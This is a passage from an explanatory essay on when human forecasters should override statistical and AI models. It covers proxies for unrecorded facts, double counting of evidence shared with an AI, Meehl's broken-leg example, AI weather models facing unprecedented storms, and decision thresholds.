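$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=b+c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=b+c\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of a line that predicts $z$ from $x$. Economists call this the short regression, because it lacks a variable, and they call $c\delta$ *omitted-variable bias*. Here it is $2\times0.5=1$. The constant term picks up the rest. If even patients with no illnesses needed help with one task on average, so that $z$ averaged $1+0.5x$, the fitted model would be $2x+2$. The extra 2 is the base-rate part, the same for everyone, while the proxy part grows with $x$.

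"Bias" is a fair name if someone wants to know what illness does. Curing one illness, without changing what the patient can do at home, would shorten the stay by one day, and a hospital that read the coefficient as an effect would expect two. For forecasting, though, 2 is the better number. If a statistician "corrected" the coefficient to 1, patients with two illnesses would get a forecast of two days and stay four on average, and those with six illnesses would get six and stay twelve. This matters to anyone who inspects a model before deciding whether to trust it. An expert may look at a coefficient, know from experience that the feature can't matter that much, and shade the forecast down. But the coefficient may be large because it also covers for something that nobody recorded. (It does so only while $x$ and $z$ keep moving together, and proxies can stop working.)

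### What models recover from images and records

Medical images offer strong evidence that data can reflect facts nobody recorded in them, such as a patient's age or sex. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained models to identify sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. They scored the models by AUC, the chance of ranking a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over organs, the AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. For sex in stomach tissue, it was 0.97. Part of that could reflect differences in which diseases men and women have, but when the researchers trained on groups of patients with similar diagnoses, the AUC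 for stomach tissue was still 0.865.

Chest X-rays are at least as revealing. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a simple linear readout from one general-purpose X-ray model identified sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78. Models can even predict insurance type to some extent. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) used only images without abnormal findings from patients under 65. Their best models separated public from private insurance with an AUC of about 0.67, compared with 0.59 using age, race and sex together. The researchers suspect that the images reflect differences in the equipment and clinics that different patients get.

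None of this proves that a model built to detect disease uses such information, as Chen, Verma and colleagues are careful to note. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) found that how strongly a model encodes a patient's age does not predict how much its disease forecasts rely on it. In one case from the same work, however, age seems to have helped. Erasing the age information from chest X-ray models made them less accurate at detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and most of that loss disappeared in comparisons of patients of the same age. Patients with an enlarged heart were on average more than four years older than those without, so the simplest explanation is that the models had been using age information from the images, even though nobody had entered the patients' ages. A radiologist who raised such a model's forecast because the patient is 80 would be adjusting for information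 that the forecast already reflected, at least partly.

The same happens with written records. Downie and colleagues also compared PREVENT, which leaves out race, with an older equation that includes it. PREVENT ranked people better (AUC 0.77 against 0.71) in a group that was 56% Black, though it also adds kidney function and statin use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review, discusses the version of PREVENT that includes a rough measure of neighbourhood deprivation, and concludes that even an imprecise social measure could replace race and keep or improve accuracy. In *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026) examined how detailed survey answers about people's lives related to nine chronic conditions. They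 found that income and education generally captured most of what the longer list could tell about disease. If a model has a patient's income and education, a social worker who has spent an hour learning about the patient's housing and food may have less to add than she thinks.

### Where proxies fall short

Many hidden facts have only weak proxies. In pancreatic tissue, the models of Chen, Verma and colleagues did little better than guessing for all three attributes. Even a respectable correlation can leave out most of a fact's value to the forecast. If the best guess from the features has a correlation of 0.5 with the hidden fact, the features explain $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of its variation. In the linear case, learning the fact itself would still add three quarters of its value. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* reports that adding social data to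 clinical data improved accuracy substantially, which could not have happened if the clinical data had already contained all the information in the social data. Unemployment in Baltimore is a milder case. It was still strongly linked to cardiovascular death after adjustment for PREVENT, while poverty, education and home ownership were not. Only 55 people died of cardiovascular disease within ten years, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

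A model can also have the right features and be too rigid to use them. For example, suppose one clinic works in English and another in Spanish, and each has equal numbers of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking patients. Patients miss 10% of their appointments when the languages match and 30% when they don't. The model has both languages on file, but it can only add a fixed number of points for the clinic's language and another for the patient's. Each clinic averages 20% missed appointments, as does each group of patients, so the model predicts 20% for everyone. A receptionist who notices a mismatch should raise that forecast by 10 points. If a more flexible model treated the combination of languages as a feature, it would already predict 30%, and she should leave the forecast alone even though she knows the same thing.

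The most troublesome proxies arise when people act on what they know. Hospital laboratories collect routine blood samples early in the morning, in time for the ward round, so a sample taken at three in the morning usually means that somebody was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes evidence that the time of a test order predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* makes the same point about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order some tests only after they become suspicious, so merely having results from those tests is associated with illness. A doctor who is uneasy about a patient, orders a test and then sees the risk score rise may take the rise as confirmation, even though her own unease may have caused part of it.

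The size of this effect varies. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a model from the records company Epic had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems. For predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test for severe illness), the AUCs were between 0.80 and 0.90, so the model was mostly not reflecting what doctors already suspected. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found little or no loss for predictions made before orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but under one definition of sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order.

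Past decisions can also change what the base rate means. Suppose nurses have always arranged home visits for patients they found to be living alone, and the visits cut those patients' risk of readmission from 50% to 40%. The training data contain the 40% rate, so the forecast accounts for living alone, but only on the assumption that the visits continue. A nurse who learns that the visiting service has closed therefore has private information.

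### Counting the same evidence twice

People can make mistakes when combining their own view with a model's, even when both views are sound. Suppose that a loan officer and a model, starting from even odds, each estimate a 73% chance that a borrower will repay. As with the two flags for a rare disease, the combined chance depends on how much their evidence overlaps. It is 88% if none of the evidence is shared, 73% if all of it is, and 79% if the officer already had half of the model's evidence. These figures follow from the formulas in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which build on earlier work by Amin and colleagues. People who treat overlapping sources as separate count the shared evidence twice, a mistake that psychologists and economists call *correlation neglect*.

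Amin and colleagues picture the world as a pool of small clues, some of which reach the person and some the AI. The *overlap coefficient*, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They measure how good each source is by its precision (one divided by the variance of its error), and write $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, of the human's clues and of the AI's. A person who neglects the overlap but gets everything else right has an average squared error of

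$$\frac{1}{S}+\lambda\,\frac{2\tau_A}{S^2},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the three precisions. The first term is the error she would have if the sources really were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap, partly because the AI brings less that is new and partly because she counts the shared clues twice. Without the AI, her error would be $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$.

The effect of improving the AI depends on $\lambda$. When less than half of the AI's clues are familiar, even a weak AI helps her, until it is so good that her double counting only makes its forecasts worse. With more overlap, a weak AI makes her forecasts worse, a better one helps, and a still better one should work alone. With the most overlap, she and the AI together never outperform the better of the two alone. The table applies the thresholds of Amin and colleagues to three levels of overlap, assuming that the person's clues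 are as precise as the prior knowledge. It gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| AI's clues that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

The harm from a weak AI can be slight. With 67% overlap and an AI half as precise as the person, her average squared error rises from 0.500 to 0.507. The last column assumes a person who never learns to allow for the overlap, so it is not a forecast that AI must replace people. Someone who does allow for it is no worse off for seeing the AI's output, and in this model she always does at least as well as the AI alone. An AI that improves by drawing more clues from the same pool will not solve the overlap problem, because the share of its clues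 that the person already has stays about the same.

People who distrust a model can double count evidence and still make the right forecast. If the loan officer ignores the overlap but gives the model's evidence only a third of its proper weight, she also arrives at 79%, because the two mistakes cancel. Teaching her only to trust the model more would make her forecast worse. Kong and colleagues looked for both mistakes in data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. The overlap was small in these data, so they provide much less evidence about whether people allowed for it.

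### Radiologists with an AI's forecast

Better evidence on double counting comes from an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Along with the X-ray, they saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities for each abnormality, both, or neither. The AI used only the X-ray, so it lacked the history but potentially shared with the radiologist any information visible in the image. Some radiologists read each of their cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the case. Others read each case first without the AI and then with it. Both designs allowed a comparison of the same radiologist's forecasts for the same patient with and without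 the AI's help.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85, and an ideal combination of its forecasts with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88. The history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's forecasts reduced the average distance between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly improve accuracy. The forecasts improved accuracy when the predicted probability of an abnormality was close to zero and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. Information that people use correctly cannot reduce their accuracy on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the forecasts badly with their own judgment.

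Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log-odds are a weighted sum of her own log-odds and the AI's evidence. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would first remove from the AI's evidence whatever her own reading had already told her, then give each a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.88 on the radiologist's own view and 0.26 on the AI's evidence, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also ignored the overlap, since the version of the model that fitted best, by a wide margin, was the one in which they removed nothing and treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

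Ignoring the overlap can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have some abnormality, that a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and that the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is higher than 15%, the AI's figure looks like further evidence for the abnormality, so she raises her estimate. But the AI's image shows the same shadow, and a reader as alarmed by it as she is would have given far more than 30%. She should probably lower her estimate. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's evidence pointed one way on its own and the other way once the radiologist's own reading was taken into account. In those cases, seeing the AI's forecast raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas using it correctly would have lowered the error by 0.085.

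The standard for accuracy was the average opinion of five chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test. The conclusions still held under several other definitions of the right answer. The AI dates from 2019 and is weak by current standards, but that matters less for a finding about how people combine evidence. In an override, the order is usually reversed: the person starts with the model's forecast and then adds their own knowledge. The arithmetic is the same either way. A radiologist who overrides the AI because of the patient's cough is using information it lacked. If she overrides it because of the shadow, she may be right that the AI misread the shadow, but she shouldn't count it as new information.

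### Questions to ask before adjusting

The fact's source is the easiest thing to check. If a case worker found it in the file that the model also uses, it is probably already a feature, however alarming it seems. Something the client said on the phone is more likely to be new. Timing can also settle the question, because a fact that arose after the features were last updated can't have affected them.

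If the fact did come from elsewhere, it helps to have a colleague who sees only the features guess it in a couple of dozen cases, since hindsight makes most facts look predictable. The more the truth surprises the colleague, the larger the adjustment may need to be. But the colleague may see patterns that the model can't, so it also helps to know whether the model can capture interactions between features or only adds up their separate effects.

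Even if nobody could have guessed a fact, the forecast may already reflect its base rate. The person then needs to know how common the fact was among the training cases, and whether the model's makers kept the cases where it was present. If they had dropped every match with an injured player, the football forecast would be 60%, and the supporter who subtracted all 20 points would be right.

If someone has acted on the fact, for example by ordering a test or opening an investigation, the record may contain a trace of it. The person who acted should compare the forecast from before the action with the one from after.

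Users of the model can answer most of this from past outcomes, without any theory about proxies. They can take earlier cases that received about the same forecast and compare those where the fact was true with those where it wasn't. Downie and colleagues did this for unemployment when they adjusted for PREVENT risk. If, with enough cases, the two groups have similar outcomes, then either the forecast already reflects the fact or the fact never mattered, and neither is a reason to override the model.

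## Rare and decisive facts the model has never seen

Comparing past cases with and without a fact works only if some of them had it. Meehl's best-known example involves a fact absent from all the past cases. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagined a sociologist predicting whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. An equation based on the professor's age, academic subject and introversion score gives a probability of 90%. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon that estimate.

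The equation lacked the fact because the sociologist had fitted it to 500 people and checked it on another 250, and none of the 750 had a broken leg. This can happen even in a careful study. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg on any given evening, a sample of 750 has a 47% chance of including no one who does, and one or two cases would be too few to estimate its effect. The fact's rarity also makes the adjustment simpler. A forecast already includes the average effect of a common fact, but a fact true of one person in 1,000 has barely changed the average, so almost the whole effect still has to be added unless some feature is a proxy for it.

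### Predicting without a precedent

According to Meehl, the sociologist can be so sure without a single case to go on because the fact belongs to a wider class. A broken leg is one of many injuries that keep people from moving about, and going to the cinema is one of many activities that require moving about. Everyone has plenty of experience of how such injuries affect such activities. So the sociologist is still relying on frequencies, but from a different and much larger set of cases than the one used to build the equation.

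The method depends on choosing the right class. Suppose we learn that the professor's sister has come to stay. Visitors take up people's evenings, which would lower the forecast, but they also want to be entertained, which would raise it. We can't tell from the news which class to use, so the forecast should stay at roughly 90%.

Meehl gave four reasons why the broken leg is such good grounds for abandoning the equation. It is an objective fact, and its link to staying at home is close to perfect. Its effect doesn't depend on other facts, since a broken leg immobilises introverts and extroverts alike. The prediction also doesn't depend on any doubtful theory.

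He contrasted the broken leg with the case of a patient called Jones, where clinicians disagree with a formula because of how they understand his psychology. An X-ray settles whether a leg is broken, but two clinicians can interview Jones and come away with different accounts of him. Even if they agree, people with the same personality don't all behave alike, and a new job or a good friend may cancel the tendency they found. The clinicians also need a theory of personality to get from their account to a forecast, and that theory may be wrong.

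Many facts that tempt people to override a model matter without being decisive. Suppose a loan officer reads that a borrower's employer is closing down. The news is objective and needs no theory, but plenty of people who lose their jobs keep up their repayments, and the effect depends on their savings, their partner's income and how soon they find other work. Unlike the professor's introversion score after a broken leg, the borrower's payment history still matters, so the news is a reason to lower the model's forecast of repayment rather than discard it.

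### Four premises that can fail

A person should replace the model's forecast because of a rare fact if the fact is true, the model's training cases did not include it, its effect is known from other evidence, and the person can tell cases like this one from ordinary cases. Under those conditions, the forecast describes a group to which this case no longer belongs.

A fact rare enough to be missing from the model's data needs stronger evidence than usual, because most weak reports of rare events are false, as with a single flag for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a broken leg, and a colleague's gossip would report one for 99% of those people and, through mix-ups, for 1% of everyone else. The gossip then raises the chance that the professor has a broken leg to only 9%. If the professor's chance of going out with a broken leg is 2%, the forecast should fall from 90% to 82%.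 The doctor's word, or a glimpse of the cast, would justify the full drop to 2%.

The second premise can fail because a fact that is new to the person may already be in the model's training data. A sample of 750 was respectable in 1957, but a modern hospital model may learn from 100,000 patients. A fact true of one patient in 1,000 would then apply to about 100 of them. If the records also show a prescription for crutches, the model may have learned most of what a broken leg implies.

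A fact that seems rare in one case is sometimes common across many. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a test that Robyn Dawes ran on the committee that admitted graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. A simple cut-off based on grades and test scores was going to eliminate the weakest applicants automatically. Dawes told the committee that it would see only those who had passed, but secretly included any eliminated applicant who seemed to have a strength that the grades and scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. Anyone who had read only one of their files might have thought it an obvious exception, but for every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The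 test measured the committee's opinions, not how the students would have done, so it doesn't prove that the strengths were worthless.

A good story is easy to mistake for the third premise, that the effect is known from elsewhere. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, give the example of doctors who for too long blamed autism on mothers who rejected their children. The evidence was that parents of autistic children could readily recall times when they had not been accepting, but presumably most parents could. Stories like this make people feel they know when to depart from a formula. Bishop and Trout accept departures by experts whose theory has already proved reliable, especially if the theory points to a fact the formula doesn't use. They also accept departures in obvious cases. For example, a psychologist they know, who developed a formula for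 predicting reoffending among people convicted of child sexual abuse, admitted that it needs correcting whenever it gives a dead person more than a zero chance.

### Finding too many broken legs

The fourth premise has attracted the most research. Psychologists have given people a formula's answer, let them depart from it when they saw fit, and compared their accuracy with the formula's. Bishop and Trout call such departures *selective defection*.

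*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviews studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could depart from it. In a study by Leli and Filskov, clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain dysfunction. A formula was right for 83% of new cases. On their own, inexperienced clinicians were right for 63% and experienced ones for 58%. Seeing the formula's answer raised these figures to 68% and 75%, but both groups would have done better by copying it. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, clinicians used personality profiles to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients. They did worse than a simple rule that was right about 70% of the time, even though they knew the rule's answer. The review concludes that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their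 right ones.

Knowing more about a subject can make people worse at judging when to override a rule. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which people picked the winners of past baseball awards. They were told, correctly, that the player whose team had finished higher in the standings won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers, but experts and non-experts both averaged fewer. The experts were more likely to remember some of the winners, yet they did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less.

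These results are a warning about overconfidence, but they are a poor test of Meehl's example. The clinicians in the first two studies had the same test results as the formula, so any exceptions they saw came from reading the same data differently. In medicine, where doctors often have information the formula lacks, Dawes and colleagues note some exceptions to the usual finding that formulas predict better. In one study, an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, though a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors. Dawes and colleagues also concede that researchers have tested selective defection in only a few settings.

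Bishop and Trout offer a more general argument. If a formula is more reliable than a person, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so someone who keeps siding with the person will lose accuracy. For yes-or-no forecasts, this is arithmetic, but it holds only for all the disagreements taken together. Suppose a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and a person disagrees with it in 200 of them, as follows.

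| How sure the person is | Disagreements | Person right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Less than certain | 180 | 42 | 138 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 140 |

If the person overrides the model whenever they disagree, the number of correct forecasts falls from 700 to 620. If the person overrides it only when certain, the number rises to 716, because 18 of the 20 confident overrides were right. A study that reported only the 620 would make this person look like a poor judge of exceptions. A bad average record therefore doesn't rule out reliable exceptions, though it does show that they can't make up most of the cases in which people feel inclined to disagree.

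The reply assumes that feeling certain is a good sign of being right, but Bishop and Trout have evidence that it is often a poor one. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them give odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Suppose someone who is right that often disagrees with a formula that is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The person will be right in only 54% of these disagreements, so overriding the formula is hardly better than tossing a coin. A doctor looking at a plaster cast is in a much better position than someone answering quiz questions, but both may feel equally certain.

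Meehl wanted clinicians to write down how sure they are of each forecast before the outcome is known, so that someone could then work out their hit rate at each level of confidence. Twenty disagreements with the model can confirm a nearly perfect sign, such as a true broken leg, but they can't distinguish a slightly useful hunch from luck. Someone who is only guessing has about one chance in 5,000 of being right in 18 or more of the 20, but a 13% chance of being right in 13 or more. Too many claims of certainty can also reveal a problem before any outcomes are known, because if a calibrated model gives each person a 90% chance of going out, at most one in ten can be certain to stay at home.

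Until someone has such a record, Meehl's rule is to depart from the formula when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom". Bishop and Trout add that people should return to the formula for the next case, because each departure weakens the habit of using it. They are probably right about habits, but banning all overrides would also be a mistake, because an override that passes Meehl's four tests reduces accuracy so little and failing to make it can be so absurd.

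### When the change affects every case

A broken leg changes the forecast of whether one person will go to the cinema, but if the cinema burns down, the forecasts for everyone in town are wrong. A distribution shift like the fire can happen in two ways that call for different responses.

A proxy may lose its link to the hidden fact. In the hospital example, patient B's forecast was 38% because 90% of patients with the same features lived alone. Suppose a new housing scheme moves most of these people into shared homes, leaving only 10% living alone. The right forecast for patients like B is now 22%, but the model will still give 38%. A nurse can still correct the forecast for each patient by asking whether they live alone, because the risk is still 40% for those who do and 20% for those who don't.

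The risk for a given kind of patient may also change, as when the home-visiting service closes and the risk for patients who live alone rises from 40% back to 50%. If living arrangements stay the same, the right forecast for patients like B is now 47%. The nurse can no longer get the right number by asking about living arrangements, because the rate she has in mind is also out of date. She needs to know about the closure and roughly how much the visits had lowered the risk.

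Critics have long argued that formulas are rigid, whereas people adapt. Dawes and colleagues reply that statisticians can revise a formula as outcomes come in, while clinicians seldom check how their patients fared years later. This reply is strong over several years, but in the first weeks after a change there are no outcomes to use in revising the formula, and someone who knows about the change can act on the first day.

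Bishop and Trout discuss a harder case, in which people only suspect that a formula doesn't apply. Researchers developed a guide to the risk of violent reoffending (the VRAG), mostly using psychiatric patients in Canada. It also worked for other groups, but as far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tested it on violent criminals in India. They argue that the guide should be compared with unaided judgement in India, and that there is no evidence that judgement carries over to new settings any better. That seems right when all anyone can say is that India is different. Their argument has much less force against someone who can name a specific change, such as the closure of a service, and say which way it pushes the outcome.

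### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested an AI weather model on tropical cyclones stronger than those it had learned from. Such models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, and repeat that step to make longer forecasts. The team retrained one of these models, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015, after deleting every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Because pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

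In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. Versions of FourCastNet trained on data that included strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. In almost all of their runs, the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the Category 5 threshold in these data. The version trained without strong storms predicted in every run that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, with the pressure staying above 980. The results were similar for all 20 storms tested. Another version, trained with the same number of samples removed at random, did about as well as the full one, so the smaller training set was not the reason.

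The weakened version forecast ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of storms as well as the others did, so nobody could have learned of its defect from its general record. A forecaster who had used it over several quiet seasons would have had good evidence for trusting it, but that evidence would have been irrelevant to Lee.

For such a model, as for Meehl's sociologist, a wider class is useful only if the same mechanism operates throughout it. Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions predicted that the Category 5 storms there would strengthen, though less accurately than the full version did, so the model could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. The version without any strong tropical storms was still trained on many storms outside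 the tropics with pressures just as low, but these didn't help. Such storms get their energy in a different way, and their winds have a different relation to pressure.

Deleting data is an artificial way to produce surprises, so tests on real record-breaking weather matter too. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that were more extreme than any value for the same place and month in the training data. It compares several AI models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model, which calculates the weather from equations of motion and energy. Most of the AI models were better overall, but the physics-based model was better on the records at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated heat records, and their errors grew almost in proportion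 to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

Newer work has weakened this conclusion considerably. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that the AI models in such tests give a single forecast, which is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that tomorrow will reach 40°C, and that otherwise it will reach 32°C. The average, 34°C, is a good forecast, but it will look bad if we check only the days that reached 40°C. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, which can be extreme. It is fairer to compare *ensembles*, sets of many runs that show how likely each outcome is.

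The AI models did better on that comparison. In forecasts of record heat in 2022, three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 run. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also used a different scoring method from Zhang and colleagues, and found that GraphCast, one of the AI models Zhang's team had tested, generally beat the physics-based model on monthly records.

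These findings don't contradict the hurricane experiment, in which Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms everywhere from the training data. A record for one place and month need not be new to the model. A July afternoon that breaks London's record would be unremarkable in Seville, and a model trained on data from both may forecast it well, much as FourCastNet could forecast strong storms in one ocean when its training data included them in another.

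Recent tests on cyclones fall between these results. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics-based ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, at least for the first part of the forecast, and the spread of its runs was not well calibrated. A forecaster therefore has more reason to correct such a model's wind speeds than its tracks. Since the wind error tends to go the same way from storm to storm, correcting all of the model's wind forecasts makes more sense than overriding only the one for the storm that looks most dangerous.

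### Why the model's confidence may not fall

In Meehl's example, the broken leg is not an input to the model, so any measure of uncertainty that uses only the inputs will be the same with or without the cast. Checking the model's calibration won't help either. If one in 1,000 of the people with a 90% forecast has a broken leg and a 2% chance of going to the movies, the share of the whole group who go falls from 90% to 89.9%.

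When the unusual fact is among the inputs, many models become more confident, although they could in principle become more cautious. Suppose a lender fits a simple model to borrowers who earn between £20,000 and £100,000. It gives a borrower on £40,000 an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1, and the odds double with every further £20,000. If a clerk types £400,000 by mistake, the odds double 18 times, to about a million to 1. The model is most confident where it has no data because its formula continues the trend beyond £100,000.

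An ensemble can fail to show uncertainty when all its runs share the same gap. For Hurricane Lee, Sun and colleagues combined five separately trained copies of each version of their model with 51 slightly different starting conditions. Every run of the version trained without strong storms predicted weakening, "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate", because all five copies had learned from the same incomplete data. Using a different AI model may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to err on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

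A separate check can compare a new case's inputs with the training data and flag the case if they are unlike anything there. This would catch the mistyped income. It might also have caught the forecasts that started when a cyclone was already strong, but only if it looked at pressure and location together, since equally low pressures were common outside the tropics. Other forecasts started a day before the storm crossed the 988-hectopascal threshold, when its pressure was still within the range of the tropical training data and only its later strengthening was new. To distrust those forecasts, a forecaster would have had to know that the training data contained almost no tropical storms above Category 2.

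## When a better forecast leaves the decision unchanged

Suppose a forecaster rightly raises the predicted wind speed of an approaching hurricane, but the authorities have already decided to evacuate the coast. The forecast is better, but the evacuation goes ahead as planned. Private information can be true, surprising and correctly weighed without changing the decision. Whether it changes the decision depends on the available actions and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

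In the readmission example, the forecasts for patient A (22%) and patient B (38%) should each move to 40% if the patient lives alone and to 20% if not. Suppose a home visit from a nurse always prevents readmission. Preventing a readmission is worth 1 and a visit costs 0.3. For a patient who would otherwise return with probability $p$, a visit is worth $p-0.3$ on average, so the hospital should send the nurse whenever $p$ is above 30%. This 30% is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best action changes.

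Going by the model alone, the hospital visits B but not A. Learning that A lives alone raises A's forecast above the threshold, so A should get a visit too. Learning the same about B doesn't change the decision, because B was already getting a visit. But if B turns out to live with others, the hospital should cancel B's visit.

| Patient | Action on the model's forecast | Answer that changes it | Chance of that answer | Gain from changing |
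|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No visit | Lives alone | 10% | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| B | Visit | Lives with others | 10% | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |

Before the nurse asks, she has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.1 for each patient, so asking is worth 0.01 on average. Decision analysts call this the *value of information*. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that they have defined it in several ways, including the most that someone should pay to learn the answer before choosing. For a hospital that adds up costs and benefits, that maximum is also 0.01, or a thirtieth of the cost of a visit. This is enough to justify a question at the bedside, but probably not a long search through old records.

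The size of a change in the forecast is a poor guide to its value. If a patient's risk rises from 50% to 90%, the nurse visits either way. For a patient whose features imply a 50% chance of living alone, the forecast is exactly 30%, and either answer moves it by only 10 points, but asking is worth 0.05. If visits cost 0.15, every patient should get one whatever they answer, so asking would be worth nothing, although the nurse would learn just as much.

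### Where the threshold comes from

The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. Their model, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, compares the results of treating and not treating, with and without the disease. Let $B$ be how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment, and $H$ how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. Treating is better when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)H$, which means

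$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

For the home visit, $B$ is 0.7, because a useful visit still costs 0.3, and $H$ is 0.3.

Treatment thresholds vary widely between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. A fact that raised the probability from 30% to 60% would probably change neither decision. The threshold also differs between patients with the same disease. It is lower for the severely ill, who lose more by going untreated, and it depends on how doctors and patients weigh the harms. Researchers have tried several times to measure the threshold but have not agreed on a method, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

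Without a threshold, people can find it hard to use a forecast. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 after their first discussion. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Caseworkers had little use for mid-range scores, because they had to decide whether to investigate, and an 8 or a 12 didn't seem to support either choice. But the screen also showed how often children with each score ended up in care. If the county had decided to investigate whenever that risk was above 5%, the threshold would have been a score of about 9, and caseworkers would have known to investigate a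 report that scored 12.

### Boundary regret

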